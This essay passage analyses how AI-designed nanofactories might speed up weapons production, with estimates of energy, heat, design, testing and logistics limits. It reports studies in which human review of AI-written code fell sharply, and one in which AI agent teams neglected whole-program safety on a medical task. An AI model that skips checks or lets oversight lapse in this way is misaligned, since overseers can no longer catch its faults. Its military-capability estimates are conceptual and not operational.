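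In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how short this time could become. Today's energy systems take about a year to generate the energy used to build them. Most of the material in a solar panel keeps it working outdoors for decades, but a rapidly growing economy could accept panels that lasted only a year. Binder's design is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, rolls out over the ground like farm sheeting, and is held down by steel staples. With batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After adding the factories that make the equipment and the delays in processing and transport, Binder estimates the shortest doubling time for energy supply at ten days to a month.

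That calculation leaves out molecular manufacturing, but Binder briefly considers advanced nanotechnology at the end. Batteries and power lines would still need about as much material, so an economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would take weeks to double. If it used all its power where and when it was generated, the thickness of the panels would limit how fast it could double, and Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

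Binder's panel can be combined with Drexler's factory in a rough calculation. The film delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, or 400 watts per kilogram. A 1 kg factory that uses 2 kilowatts therefore needs 5 kg of film. To double both, it has to make 6 kg of equipment, which takes 60,000 seconds instead of 10,000. In general,

doubling time = *T* + *e*/*p*,

where *T* is the time the factory takes to make its own mass, *e* is the energy cost per kilogram and *p* is the average power from a kilogram of panel. The second term is the panel's payback time, and speeding up the factory does nothing to shorten it.

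The doubling time is about 17 hours at 20 MJ per kilogram, about six days at 200 MJ, and about two weeks at Phoenix's 500 MJ. With a six-day doubling time, 1 kg of factories would take five and a half months to grow to 268,000 tonnes, compared with four weeks if they doubled daily. Energy supply could therefore greatly slow a solar-powered build-up, though not to the pace of ordinary industry.

The formula is optimistic because it leaves out cables, batteries and the labour of laying the film. It also assumes that the factory can make solar panels, but a factory limited to carbon and hydrogen couldn't make Binder's film, which contains lead and iodine. Phoenix suggests a collector with a diamond cell instead, and expects it to generate as much energy as it took to make within a few days, but nobody has built one. Land would eventually be a constraint too, because 2 terawatts would require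 50,000 square kilometres of film, about the area of Slovakia.

### How much heat can the planet take?

In 1999 Freitas put the limit on waste heat for the whole planet at about 10<sup>15</sup> watts, or 1,000 terawatts, and called this a fairly liberal estimate. Spread over the Earth's surface, that much heat comes to 2 watts per square metre, about half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, and the heat from this is negligible compared with the warming from the carbon dioxide humanity has emitted.

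Ordinary growth would take centuries to make waste heat a serious problem. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) calculates that a civilisation whose energy use grew by about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. Its energy use would double about 14 times in that period. Factories that doubled every day could grow by the same factor in two weeks if they had enough energy.

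A war might be over before the climate had time to respond. Running at Freitas's limit of 10<sup>15</sup> watts for a month would release 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> joules, enough to warm the atmosphere by about half a degree if none of the heat escaped or went into the sea. But a country producing at that rate would overheat its own territory long before it overheated the planet. If a country the size of France released all that heat within its borders, it would average 1,800 watts per square metre, more than the midday sun delivers.

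Solar power mostly avoids adding heat. Freitas and Merkle quote the physicist Freeman Dyson, who imagined a self-copying machine that consumes desert rock and runs on sunlight. Dyson said it "generates no waste heat at all" because it uses energy that would have warmed the desert anyway. That is nearly right, although a dark panel absorbs more sunlight than pale sand. But generating 10<sup>15</sup> watts with Binder's film would take up a sixth of the world's land.

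Freitas's paper of 2000 asks how fast grey goo could consume the living world without giving itself away by its heat. A planet at temperature *T* radiates energy at a rate proportional to *T*<sup>4</sup>. Subtracting the sunlight it receives leaves the power that the machines can use without making it any hotter:

time for the last doubling = *E* ÷ (4π*R*<sup>2</sup>εσ*T*<sup>4</sup> − *P*<sub>sun</sub>).

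Here *E* is the heat released in the last doubling, *R* is the Earth's radius, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and *P*<sub>sun</sub> is the incoming sunlight. If warming is limited to 4 °C, the machines can use about 10<sup>16</sup> watts. Freitas finds that at 100 MJ per kilogram they would need about 20 months. If they let the planet warm to 300 kelvin, they would need about seven months. They can double every 100 seconds until the planet reaches that temperature. After that, their total power is fixed, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

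The same thing would happen to nanofactories at any fixed power supply, so this is the most useful part of the paper for the weapons question. The 20-month estimate is much less reliable. Freitas's total assumes 100 MJ for every kilogram of living matter on Earth, but only about 23% of that matter is carbon that could become machines, and the last doubling would make only half of those machines. If the 100 MJ figure applies to each kilogram of finished machines, as Freitas defines it, the estimate falls from 20 months to a little over two.

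The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that the goo would not need to go slowly once people had noticed it, and that its designers might get the energy needed well below 100 MJ per kilogram. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven months shrink to about three weeks. McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected that goo that cut living things into pieces and converted only a tenth of them would be just as deadly and release far less heat.

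McCluskey's objection is even stronger for ordinary weapons, because an arsenal needs only a tiny fraction of the mass that grey goo would convert. Making a million tonnes of weapons at 20 MJ per kilogram would release 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in a sixth of a second.

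## Could AI supply the designs and software?

AI could probably write most of a nanofactory's software and design most of its products, perhaps before anyone had built the factory. AI is much less likely to work out the chemistry without years of laboratory experiments. The limits on carbon, electricity and cooling would all allow a large arsenal, but the factory's owner could make nothing without a working design.

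### Four things to design

The most basic designs are for reactions. A chemist has to choose a molecular tool, the path it follows towards the workpiece, and the arrangement of atoms around the target. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle described on paper a set of nine tools that could build diamond and could also make and reload one another. Their scheme has 328 reaction steps, and they also examined 354 side reactions that might spoil those steps. The calculations took about 100,000 hours of processor time.

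The tools would then build molecular parts such as bearings, motors and pumps. A chemically stable part can still be useless if it jams, flexes too much or wastes energy through friction, so its designer has to study how it moves as well as whether it holds together.

The control programs for Phoenix's tabletop factory would have to send instructions to 18 trillion production modules, detect broken fabricators, bring in spares, and get each block to the next stage on time.

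Somebody also has to design the products. Existing drawings would be only a rough guide, because the materials would be different. A steel bracket bends before it breaks, but a diamond one would crack, so an engineer couldn't simply change the material and keep the same design.

### How to describe 10<sup>25</sup> atoms

A kilogram of carbon contains 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms. At Phoenix's 400 bits per atom, separate instructions for each atom would total 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits, more than 10,000 times the data the world now generates in a year.

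Repetition removes most of this, because every fabricator making the same kind of block can use the same instruction file. One of Phoenix's blocks contains up to 1.4 billion atoms, so its instructions take up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

The designer still has to specify where the blocks go. The largest product of Phoenix's factory contains about 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> of them. Ten bits are enough to identify one block from a catalogue of 1,000 kinds, but a list giving the kind of block at every position would fill 180 million gigabytes.

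Layered design avoids the list. Phoenix's factory joins pieces eight at a time in 19 stages. Suppose each stage has its own catalogue of 1,000 pieces, and each entry simply names eight entries from the catalogue below. The arrangement of the whole product then takes

19 stages × 1,000 entries × 8 parts × 10 bits ≈ 1.5 million bits,

or about 190 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. The files for the 1,000 basic blocks would add at most 70,000 gigabytes, and far less if the inside of each block were mostly regular crystal.

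Chip engineers already work like this, building circuits with billions of transistors from libraries of standard parts. Living things depend on repetition too. The human genome fits in less than a gigabyte, although a human body contains about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> atoms.

A small design file can still take a lot of work to produce. Somebody has to design a thousand blocks that fit together, and each layer of design saves effort only if designers can rely on the layers below it. If a block overheats or flexes in a way its description leaves out, the person designing an aircraft wing has to think about molecules again.

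### A supercomputer in 1946

The futurist Michael Anissimov predicted that the first nanofactory able to copy itself would set off near-exponential growth in factories and products. Hall disagreed in a post for the Foresight Institute, comparing the first nanofactories to ENIAC, the American computer of 1946. He argued that hardly anyone would have the skill to get useful work out of them. Each new gadget would take skilled scientists thousands of steps, he wrote, and the factories would be "very lucky to replicate themselves before they break down."

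Even an advanced nanofactory would be of little immediate use if it arrived today. Hall compares its owner to someone in 1946 who receives a Blue Gene, an IBM supercomputer of the 2000s, with no software and only a panel of lights and switches for entering programs in binary. The machine would be extremely powerful, but its owner would need years of work to get much use from it.

The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a nanofactory would come with a stock of weapon designs in its memory. But programmers in 1946 had almost no other computers to practise on, whereas engineers today can write a nanofactory's software and test it on a simulated factory long before a real one exists.

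Drexler proposed something similar in *Engines of Creation*, which he called "design-ahead". Engineers would design products for machines that nobody could yet build, so the designs would be ready when the machines arrived. One precedent is Difference Engine No. 2, a mechanical calculator. Charles Babbage finished the drawings in 1849, and London's Science Museum built the calculating section in 1991. It worked after the builders corrected some mistakes in the drawings.

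A nanofactory's designers have no design rules based on test production. Nobody has measured the strength of a joint between Phoenix's blocks or the friction in a diamond bearing. Babbage, by contrast, knew how brass gears behave, and chip designers whose production line isn't ready get rules from the manufacturer based on test production.

Design-ahead is therefore most useful for products whose performance depends on bulk properties. An engineer can design an airframe today for an assumed strength and weight, then adjust it when somebody measures the real material. Flight software needs even less adjustment. But if a reaction fails in the laboratory, there is no bulk property to adjust for, and the chemist may have to start again with another tool.

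Design-ahead could remove much of the delay Hall expected. A government with a library of finished designs might go from its first reliable nanofactory to useful weapons in months instead of decades. The library would also be easy to hide, because it needs no feedstock and gives off almost no heat.

### What AI has changed

Hall expected "fairly capable AI" to help with product designs and manufacturing methods by the time nanofactories worked. Such AI has arrived before the nanofactories. In the Infobae news article *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, Montoro (2026) describes the prospectus that the AI company Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the three months to the end of that month, the company's average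 engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Montoro points out that the prospectus doesn't define "contribution" or give the share of Claude's code that went into use without human changes. The amount of useful software therefore probably grew by much less than 45 times. But Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line, so a shortage of programmers looks like a much weaker limit than it did when Hall wrote.

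AI has also become good at choosing experiments, at least in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming, using eight AI research problems. The model described each experiment, a fixed coding agent carried it out on a single processor, and the model used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt had a budget of 40 processor-hours. At least two human experts tried each problem with the same budget and coding agent, and the best human attempt became the standard.

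Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the eight problems, was 2.3 times as efficient with processor time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. Most of the leading models' recent gain has been in reaching a good result sooner. Their efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months.

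AI agents can also work in very large teams. In September 2026, about 10,000 of them solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. The number of agents comes from the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Together they worked about 880,000 hours, which would take one person about 440 years of full-time work. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

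The 88 hours may not include all the thinking behind the proof. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* describes a dispute between OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had spent months on a proof. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. Either way, no human team could have done the remaining work in four days.

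### Proteins and atomic forces

Protein design is the best evidence that AI can design molecular machinery, because laboratories test the results. BindCraft, a program described in *Nature* in 2025, designs proteins that stick to a chosen target. The share of designs that worked ranged from 10% to 100% across a dozen targets and averaged about 46%. A few years earlier, laboratories often had to screen thousands of designs to find a handful that worked.

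That greatly reduces the number of experiments needed, but about half the designs still failed, and the researchers had to make them to find out which. A laboratory can make and test many proteins at once in solution, but mechanosynthesis has no equally quick test yet because a microscope works on one site at a time. Sticking to a target is also much simpler than moving a reactive molecule to a chosen atom.

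AI can also speed up the simulation of other molecules. The usual method in quantum chemistry, density functional theory, estimates the energy of the electrons around a given arrangement of atoms, and from that the forces on each atom. Machine-learning models trained on past calculations can predict those forces thousands of times faster. In 2025 Meta released more than 100 million such calculations, on molecules of up to 350 atoms, to train these models.

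With a fast model, a designer could test millions of possible tools instead of a few dozen. But the model is trained on approximate calculations and reproduces their errors. It may also do badly on arrangements of atoms unlike its training examples, such as a strained tool about to snap away from a crystal.

### What can a computer check?

According to Scientific American, certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct. The magazine also notes that infinite speed is impossible in nature, so although the proof settles what the equations imply, the equations must stop describing a real fluid before its speed becomes infinite.

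Nanofactory software has the same limitation. A computer could prove that a control program never sends two blocks to the same place, provided every fabricator behaves as the programmer assumed. Testing that assumption requires a sufficiently accurate simulation or a working fabricator.

CBN's carbon transfers show how accurate the simulation has to be. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the germanium bond, which has to break, was stronger than the silicon bond by 0.061 electronvolts, while Blue and colleagues calculated a difference of 0.029. Bond energies calculated with density functional theory are commonly wrong by around 0.1 electronvolts, so neither calculation could reliably identify the weaker bond, and both got it wrong. Blue and colleagues acknowledge that the tiny difference and the limits of their model "complicate product prediction".

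At 4 kelvin there is almost no heat to help a bond break, so if the weaker bond always broke first, an error of less than 0.1 electronvolts would change the forecast from "never works" to "always works". More accurate methods exist, but they require a lot of computation. For the standard one, the amount rises with roughly the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies the computation by about 128.

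A fuller simulation did better than the comparison of two bonds. Cowie and colleagues modelled the tool's approach and withdrawal step by step, and the simulated tool released its carbon as the real one did. But they published the simulation together with the experiments, so it is stronger evidence that simulation can explain a reaction than that it can predict one.

The surrounding atoms also make the result harder to predict. To pull a silicon atom out of the surface, the tool has to break three bonds, each of which takes 2.2 to 2.6 electronvolts to break. Each bond is much weaker than the tool's own bonds, but the three together are stronger, so the result depends on whether they break one at a time. Cowie and colleagues found by experiment that the tool often pulled an atom out of bare silicon but almost never did when there was hydrogen on the surface.

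Simulation is more useful when the difference it predicts is large compared with its error, as with Blue and colleagues' silicon-removing tool. Replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon raised the calculated strength of the bond to 5.488 electronvolts. That is about 0.30 more than the silicon–carbon bond, a difference three times the usual error. The calculation was a good guide, since the tool never failed in their tests, though its shorter legs may also have helped.

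Unexpected failures are harder to simulate. Of the 351 attempts that Cowie and colleagues counted, 11 had one-off results that they couldn't trace to any known pathway. In the cases where the tool took a neighbouring hydrogen atom, they suggest that the tool may have bent or been slightly out of position, or that the hydrogen may have tunnelled, a quantum effect in which an atom crosses an energy barrier without enough energy to climb it. Many simulations treat atomic nuclei as classical particles and would miss the tunnelling.

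### Can better reasoning replace laboratory time?

The optimistic view is that an AI could search a vast number of possible reactions and send the laboratory only those with a wide margin for error, without having to predict all of chemistry. The chance that heat pushes a reaction over an energy barrier *E* to an unwanted outcome is very roughly *e*<sup>−*E*/k<sub>B</sub>T</sup>. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.65 electronvolts gives a failure rate of about one in 100 billion, close to the rate needed for a flawless micrometre-wide cube. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in the predicted barrier changes that rate almost fiftyfold, but a designer can allow for the error by choosing a barrier of 0.75 electronvolts.

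This is a good argument, and the silicon-removing tool is a small example of it. But the argument covers only the failures somebody has thought to simulate. An AI might think of more failures than a human chemist would, but nobody has shown that it could find them all.

The opposing view is that laboratory work limits the pace of progress. Hall remarks that software people easily forget how hard it is to make things work in the physical world, and that computing has developed about ten times as fast as industry in general. A chemist has to make each new tool molecule, put it on a surface in a vacuum and cool the microscope before the first attempt, and faster thinking doesn't shorten any of these steps. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, so their finding may not apply to this kind of work.

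They also point out that extra equipment isn't equivalent to extra time. More processors allow more experiments in each round of learning from results, but a longer programme allows more rounds. Similarly, ten microscopes would produce ten times as much data per round as one, but the next round still couldn't start until the current round finished.

The disagreement comes down to how much AI would reduce the amount of laboratory work. If a programme needs *D* years of design and *L* years of experiments, and the two can't overlap, then

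time = *D*/*d* + *L*/*r*,

where *d* is the speed-up in design and *r* is the reduction in laboratory time. Take a 20-year programme that is half design and half experiment. Instant design alone would cut it to ten years. If AI also chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, it would take a little over four years, and a tenfold reduction in experiments would bring it down to one. Nobody has measured *r* for mechanosynthesis, so anyone who forecasts a nanofactory soon after advanced AI is mostly guessing at this number.

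Very low failure rates are especially hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a reaction fails less than once in *N* attempts, an experimenter needs about 3*N* attempts without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 billion attempts would take about 570,000 years at one attempt a minute, roughly the speed of Oak Ridge's microscope. A single device performing a million operations per second could do it in three and a half days.

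Early designers would have to rely on simulation to study rare faults, or build factories that could correct them. Once fast machines existed, testing for these faults would take less than a week. Laboratory time will probably be the main limit until the first nanofactory is built, and a much smaller one afterwards.

### Testing the products

Even if a nanofactory made trial parts within hours and an AI redesigned them overnight, the finished weapons would still need testing. The American F-35 fighter made more than 9,200 test flights between 2006 and 2018. But a government with nanofactories could presumably build a hundred test aircraft, which could complete that many flights in about three months if each flew once a day.

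But a test flight can expose a fault that makes the following flights pointless until engineers fix it. Three months is therefore a minimum for anything as complicated as a fighter, even if AI supplied every fix immediately. A government in a hurry would probably begin with simple drones and close copies of weapons for which it already had years of test results. Radically new weapons would take longer, because nobody would have good enough data to trust the simulations.

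## Could production on this scale be managed?

In theory, the processes inside a nanofactory look manageable if faults are rare. Testing, delivering and using the products would be harder. Weapons production grew greatly in the Second World War and in Ukraine, but shortages of fuel, skilled crews and working radio links then limited what the weapons could do. AI could ease some of these shortages, though studies of programmers suggest that speeding up the first step of a long process yields a much smaller gain in the final result.

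### One set of instructions for every device

A nanofactory might contain 10<sup>15</sup> devices or more, too many for anyone to instruct separately. The usual proposal is a "broadcast architecture", in which one central computer sends the same instructions to many simple machines that don't store the plans themselves. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, whose nucleus sends out instructions that up to ten million ribosomes follow.

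In Phoenix's version, the central computer broadcasts the whole product file to every production module through a branching network. The signal's route identifies each module's position in the factory. The module's own computer then works out which blocks belong there and keeps only the relevant instructions. Modules never need to exchange messages. Sending a terabyte in three hours takes about 0.7 gigabits per second, comparable to a fast home internet connection.

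Freitas and Merkle call the arrangement "inherently safe" because the machines can't work without the central computer. This protects well against runaway copying but not against misuse by the owner, and a mistake in the file would reach every module at once.

### Nine units for every eight

Phoenix adopts Drexler's estimate that natural radiation has up to a 3% chance per year of damaging a cubic micrometre of small machinery, or 0.024% for one fabricator. At that rate, about a million of the tabletop factory's 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> working fabricators would break every second.

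Phoenix therefore installs nine units for every eight the factory needs, at each of the first four levels of assembly. A group of nine fails only if at least two of its units fail. If each unit fails independently with probability *q*, the probability that the group fails is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>9</sup> − 9*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>8</sup> ≈ 36*q*<sup>2</sup>.

Because *q* is squared, each extra level makes failure much rarer.

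| Unit | Chance of failure within a year |
|---|---|
| One fabricator | 2.4 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Group of nine fabricators | 2.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Nine of those groups | 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Nine of the units above | 9.7 × 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| Nine of the units above | 3.4 × 10<sup>−35</sup> |

With three levels of spares, the factory would depend on 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> groups, and the chance that any of them failed within a year would be about 0.03%. Phoenix adds the fourth level in case the damage estimate is too low. With it, the factory would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a year, even at ten times the estimated damage rate. The four levels together require 60% more fabricators, because (9/8)<sup>4</sup> is about 1.6.

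Spares lower the failure rate from one level to the next only if fewer than about 3.2% of units fail. If 10% failed, 23% of the groups of nine would fail, and 64% of the groups at the next level. A fabricator that made mistakes as often as today's best mechanosynthesis would almost never finish a block, so no practical number of spares would be enough. Phoenix assumes far more accurate chemistry, and says that without it the factory would need some way to find and discard bad blocks.

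The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but one radioactive particle could wreck several neighbouring fabricators. Phoenix relies on shielding to stop the particles that do such concentrated damage. If the shielding didn't stop them, designers would have to put the spares further apart.

Each module deals with its own faults. A jammed fabricator is easy to notice, and the module can find a misshapen block by running a plate over the block's surface. It then shuts down the faulty fabricator, leaves the bad block inside permanently, and uses a neighbouring fabricator to make a replacement. Radiation would spoil about 10 billion blocks every three-hour cycle. The module's computer also needs protection, so two processors run the same program and compare results. If they disagree, spare processors restart the work from the last saved point.

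Phoenix's design doesn't check for damage inside a block, so products have to work even if some parts fail. Phoenix estimates that the tiny motors needed to produce one watt would take a damaging hit every few days. A weapon full of such machinery would need built-in spares or regular maintenance to be reliable after a year in storage.

### Outside the factory

Somebody also has to install the factories. In the 30-day build-up described earlier, the stock grows by 134,000 tonnes on the last day of copying. If that growth consists of 1 kg machines, and each takes ten minutes to connect to power, feedstock and cooling, installing them would take 2.8 million people working eight-hour shifts. With one-tonne factories that take an hour each, about 17,000 people could do it, but larger factories copy themselves more slowly. Robots could do the work instead, though the owner would have to build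 them first.

A finished weapon still has a long way to go. Inspectors have to accept it, and somebody has to store it, transport it, train people to use it, find a target and give an order. Afterwards it needs repair or replacement. Suppose a new weapon takes 100 weeks to reach the troops and fabrication accounts for 30 of them. Instant fabrication would cut the total to 70 weeks, a saving of only 30%. In general,

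new time = old time × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*),

where *f* is fabrication's share of the time and *s* is how many times faster it becomes. A factory ten times as fast already saves 27 of the 30 weeks, so further improvements hardly matter.

Fabrication takes up a larger share of the production time for a weapon that already works. If design and testing took 40 of the 100 weeks, a repeat order would take 60, and instant fabrication would halve that. Nanofactories would therefore speed up the mass production of proven weapons much more than the introduction of new ones.

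Once production is under way, the slowest step between factory and battlefield limits how many weapons can be used each day. If a factory makes 1,000 drones a day, but lorries can deliver 600 and crews can fly 250, doubling the factory's output only adds to the stockpile. A government planning a short, intense attack could still find that stockpile very useful if it trained enough crews beforehand.

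Inspection need not be the slowest step, because the weapons would be nearly identical. If 300 randomly chosen drones all work, an inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the batch are faulty, whether the batch contains ten thousand drones or a million. But this shows only that the drones work under the test conditions, and every drone in the batch could still fail if the enemy has a new jammer.

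### Aircraft in the Second World War

American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944. Output doubled about once a year, in a country with a huge car industry to convert and no bombing at home. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in 1941 but didn't reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944, partly because the army kept changing the design and Ford's specialised tools took a long time to adapt. The army eventually sent many finished bombers to separate centres for modification.

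A nanofactory would have avoided much of this delay, since its owner would only have needed to load a new file. But the army would still have had to learn from crews in combat which changes to make.

Germany's experience is a clearer warning against judging military strength by the number of weapons built. It built nearly 40,000 aircraft in 1944, its highest total of the war. But Allied bombing cut its production of synthetic aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September, and its flying schools had shortened their courses. Many new fighters had no fuel or went to pilots with too little training to survive for long, so more aircraft factories would have made almost no difference.

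### Drones in Ukraine

Small electric drones need no aviation fuel or onboard pilot, and Ukraine has expanded production much faster than wartime America did. In 2024 Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset, and it planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

Early in 2025, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, estimated that 60–80% of these drones failed to reach their targets, but credited small drones with roughly two-thirds of Russia's equipment losses. So mass production works even when most of the drones miss. But if 30% get through, raising that to 60% is as useful as doubling production, and it depends on better radios, software and pilots.

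Jamming also makes stockpiled drones obsolete quickly. Both sides keep changing radio frequencies, and Ukrainian units often modify new drones in their own workshops before flying them. A million identical drones could be out of date before anybody used them. A nanofactory's owner could avoid this problem by storing feedstock and printing the latest version when needed, at least for the parts the nanofactory could make.

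Finding enough pilots would be a bigger problem. At 20 MJ per kilogram, a one-gigawatt site could make 430,000 10 kg drones a day. If a crew of three can fly ten a day, flying them all would take 129,000 people on duty each day, plus the people who supply them. A country that wanted to fly that many would have a strong reason to make them autonomous.

### Fielding a swarm

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examined whether swarms of autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as at least a million deaths across several regions. They thought this unlikely in the near term, mainly because of limits on production and cost. Their evidence included a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the next decade.

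Ukraine bought 18 times that number in 2024 alone. The comparison is loose, since most of Ukraine's drones are much cheaper and simpler than the ones in the forecast. But the limit on production has turned out to be much weaker than it looked. Maas and colleagues partly anticipated this. They noted that people bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, and that attacks on a catastrophic scale could become feasible if that whole industry switched to weapons. They also made an exception for "truly radical manufacturing breakthroughs", which would include nanofactories.

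The other barriers that Maas and colleagues described would mostly remain after such a breakthrough. Very small drones can't carry much or fly far. Putting more explosive on each one makes explosives the bottleneck, and a factory limited to carbon and hydrogen couldn't supply them. Armed forces are slow to adopt new equipment, and an early accident can put them off it. They also doubted that terrorists could prepare an attack on this scale without anyone noticing.

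The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that a swarm attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. Half of that pays for the drones, at $100 each, and half for delivering them. Free drones would therefore only halve the cost, unless the delivery systems also became cheaper.

### Could AI do the managing?

AI could plan deliveries, schedule repairs and coordinate large numbers of people. Forethought imagines workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI advises them and adjusts the plan. It guesses that better-run organisations could produce about three times as much, because the top firms are about three times as productive as the average. This estimate is probably too high, since top firms may also have better equipment and staff. Even if it is right, a stock of factories that doubles every day would take only 38 hours to outgrow a threefold improvement.

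The best evidence so far comes from software, because programmers have adopted AI widely. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. They also found no increase in the use of new apps.

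Those figures slightly overstate the gap. The study has no estimate of releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a summary from MIT's business school. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, so the fairer comparison is 140% with 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that comes after coding, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that work. In a simple two-step version of their model, output is

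*Y* = (½*A*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where *A* is the work AI speeds up and *H* is the human work that follows. If both start at 1 and *A* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%.

One company did double a later measure of output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of completed code changes. The firm reached that target in the tenth month, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. In the paper's main estimate, AI itself accounts for an increase of about 46%, and wider trends at the firm account for the rest. The gain from adopting AI was larger in newer collections of code (44%) than in older ones (12%), which is discouraging for armed forces that run on decades-old systems.

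However, each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated review filled much of the gap. The flat reversal rate is reassuring, but it would not reflect faults that nobody had noticed yet.

People who run fleets of AI agents seem to check even less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, reports that the human review rate fell below 30% for these operators, compared with about 80% for code changes made without AI. The operators' rate was already about 50% in early 2024, so the agents probably explain only part of the difference.

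AI agents could check one another, but in teams, like people in organisations, they can focus on their own tasks and neglect the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, teams of a manager and eight coders produced programs whose detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. Team members tended to stick to their own modules and were less likely to test the whole program or fix problems outside their assignments.

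Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most effective remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the program, and to give the whole team a written safety specification. A weapons programme could copy this with little effort. But Mythos Preview had the largest gap of five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on another, so good teamwork on one job is weak evidence of good teamwork on the next. A team of nine is also far smaller than a national arsenal would need.

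These results carry over to weapons only in part. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, where AI is most advanced. An army can't undo a missile strike on the wrong building the way a programmer can reverse a bad change in minutes. Moving, storing and repairing weapons also takes physical work that better planning can't remove. But one set of tests can cover a million copies of a drone, whereas each code change is different and needs its own review. A government at war can also skip checks that a software company wouldn't. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to weapons, though the bottleneck is likely to appear wherever people still have to do a later step.

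That may cause the most trouble in targeting. If officers spent one minute approving each of 430,000 drone strikes, about 900 of them would need a full shift, which a large army could provide. It would be harder to ensure that they used the minute to examine the strike properly. At the firm He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month as the workload grew, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

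## What weapons and tools of oppression could it supply?

Molecular manufacturing would be most useful for making familiar weapons in much larger numbers. It would help least with nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium that no nanofactory could create. It might also lead to new weapons, especially very small autonomous machines, though writing their software would probably take more work than making their parts. For a dictator, the biggest change could be robots that replace police and soldiers, because regimes often fall when their troops stop obeying.

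### More, better and new weapons

Modern armies can quickly run out of their best weapons. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would use up some of its long-range precision weapons in less than a week of war over Taiwan. Replacements take years, largely because a few specialised suppliers make the parts. Nanofactories could make and join most of those parts, so their owner could keep fighting long after an opponent ran short. The owner would still need explosives, propellant and any components whose elements the factories couldn't handle, since a missile missing any of these would be useless.

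Stronger materials and smaller computers would also improve almost every type of weapon, as Phoenix and Treder point out in their chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Aircraft are a good example, because range depends on the logarithm of the take-off weight divided by the weight with empty tanks. Suppose the structure accounts for 40% of the take-off weight and fuel for 30%. If diamond parts halved the weight of the structure and extra fuel took up the saving, the range would grow by a factor of

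ln(1/0.5) ÷ ln(1/0.7) ≈ 1.9.

An air force could then attack from bases nearly twice as far away. Nanofactories would make the airframe easier to produce, but not the whole engine. Diamond burns in air at temperatures well below those inside a jet engine, so the engine's hottest parts would still have to come from elsewhere.

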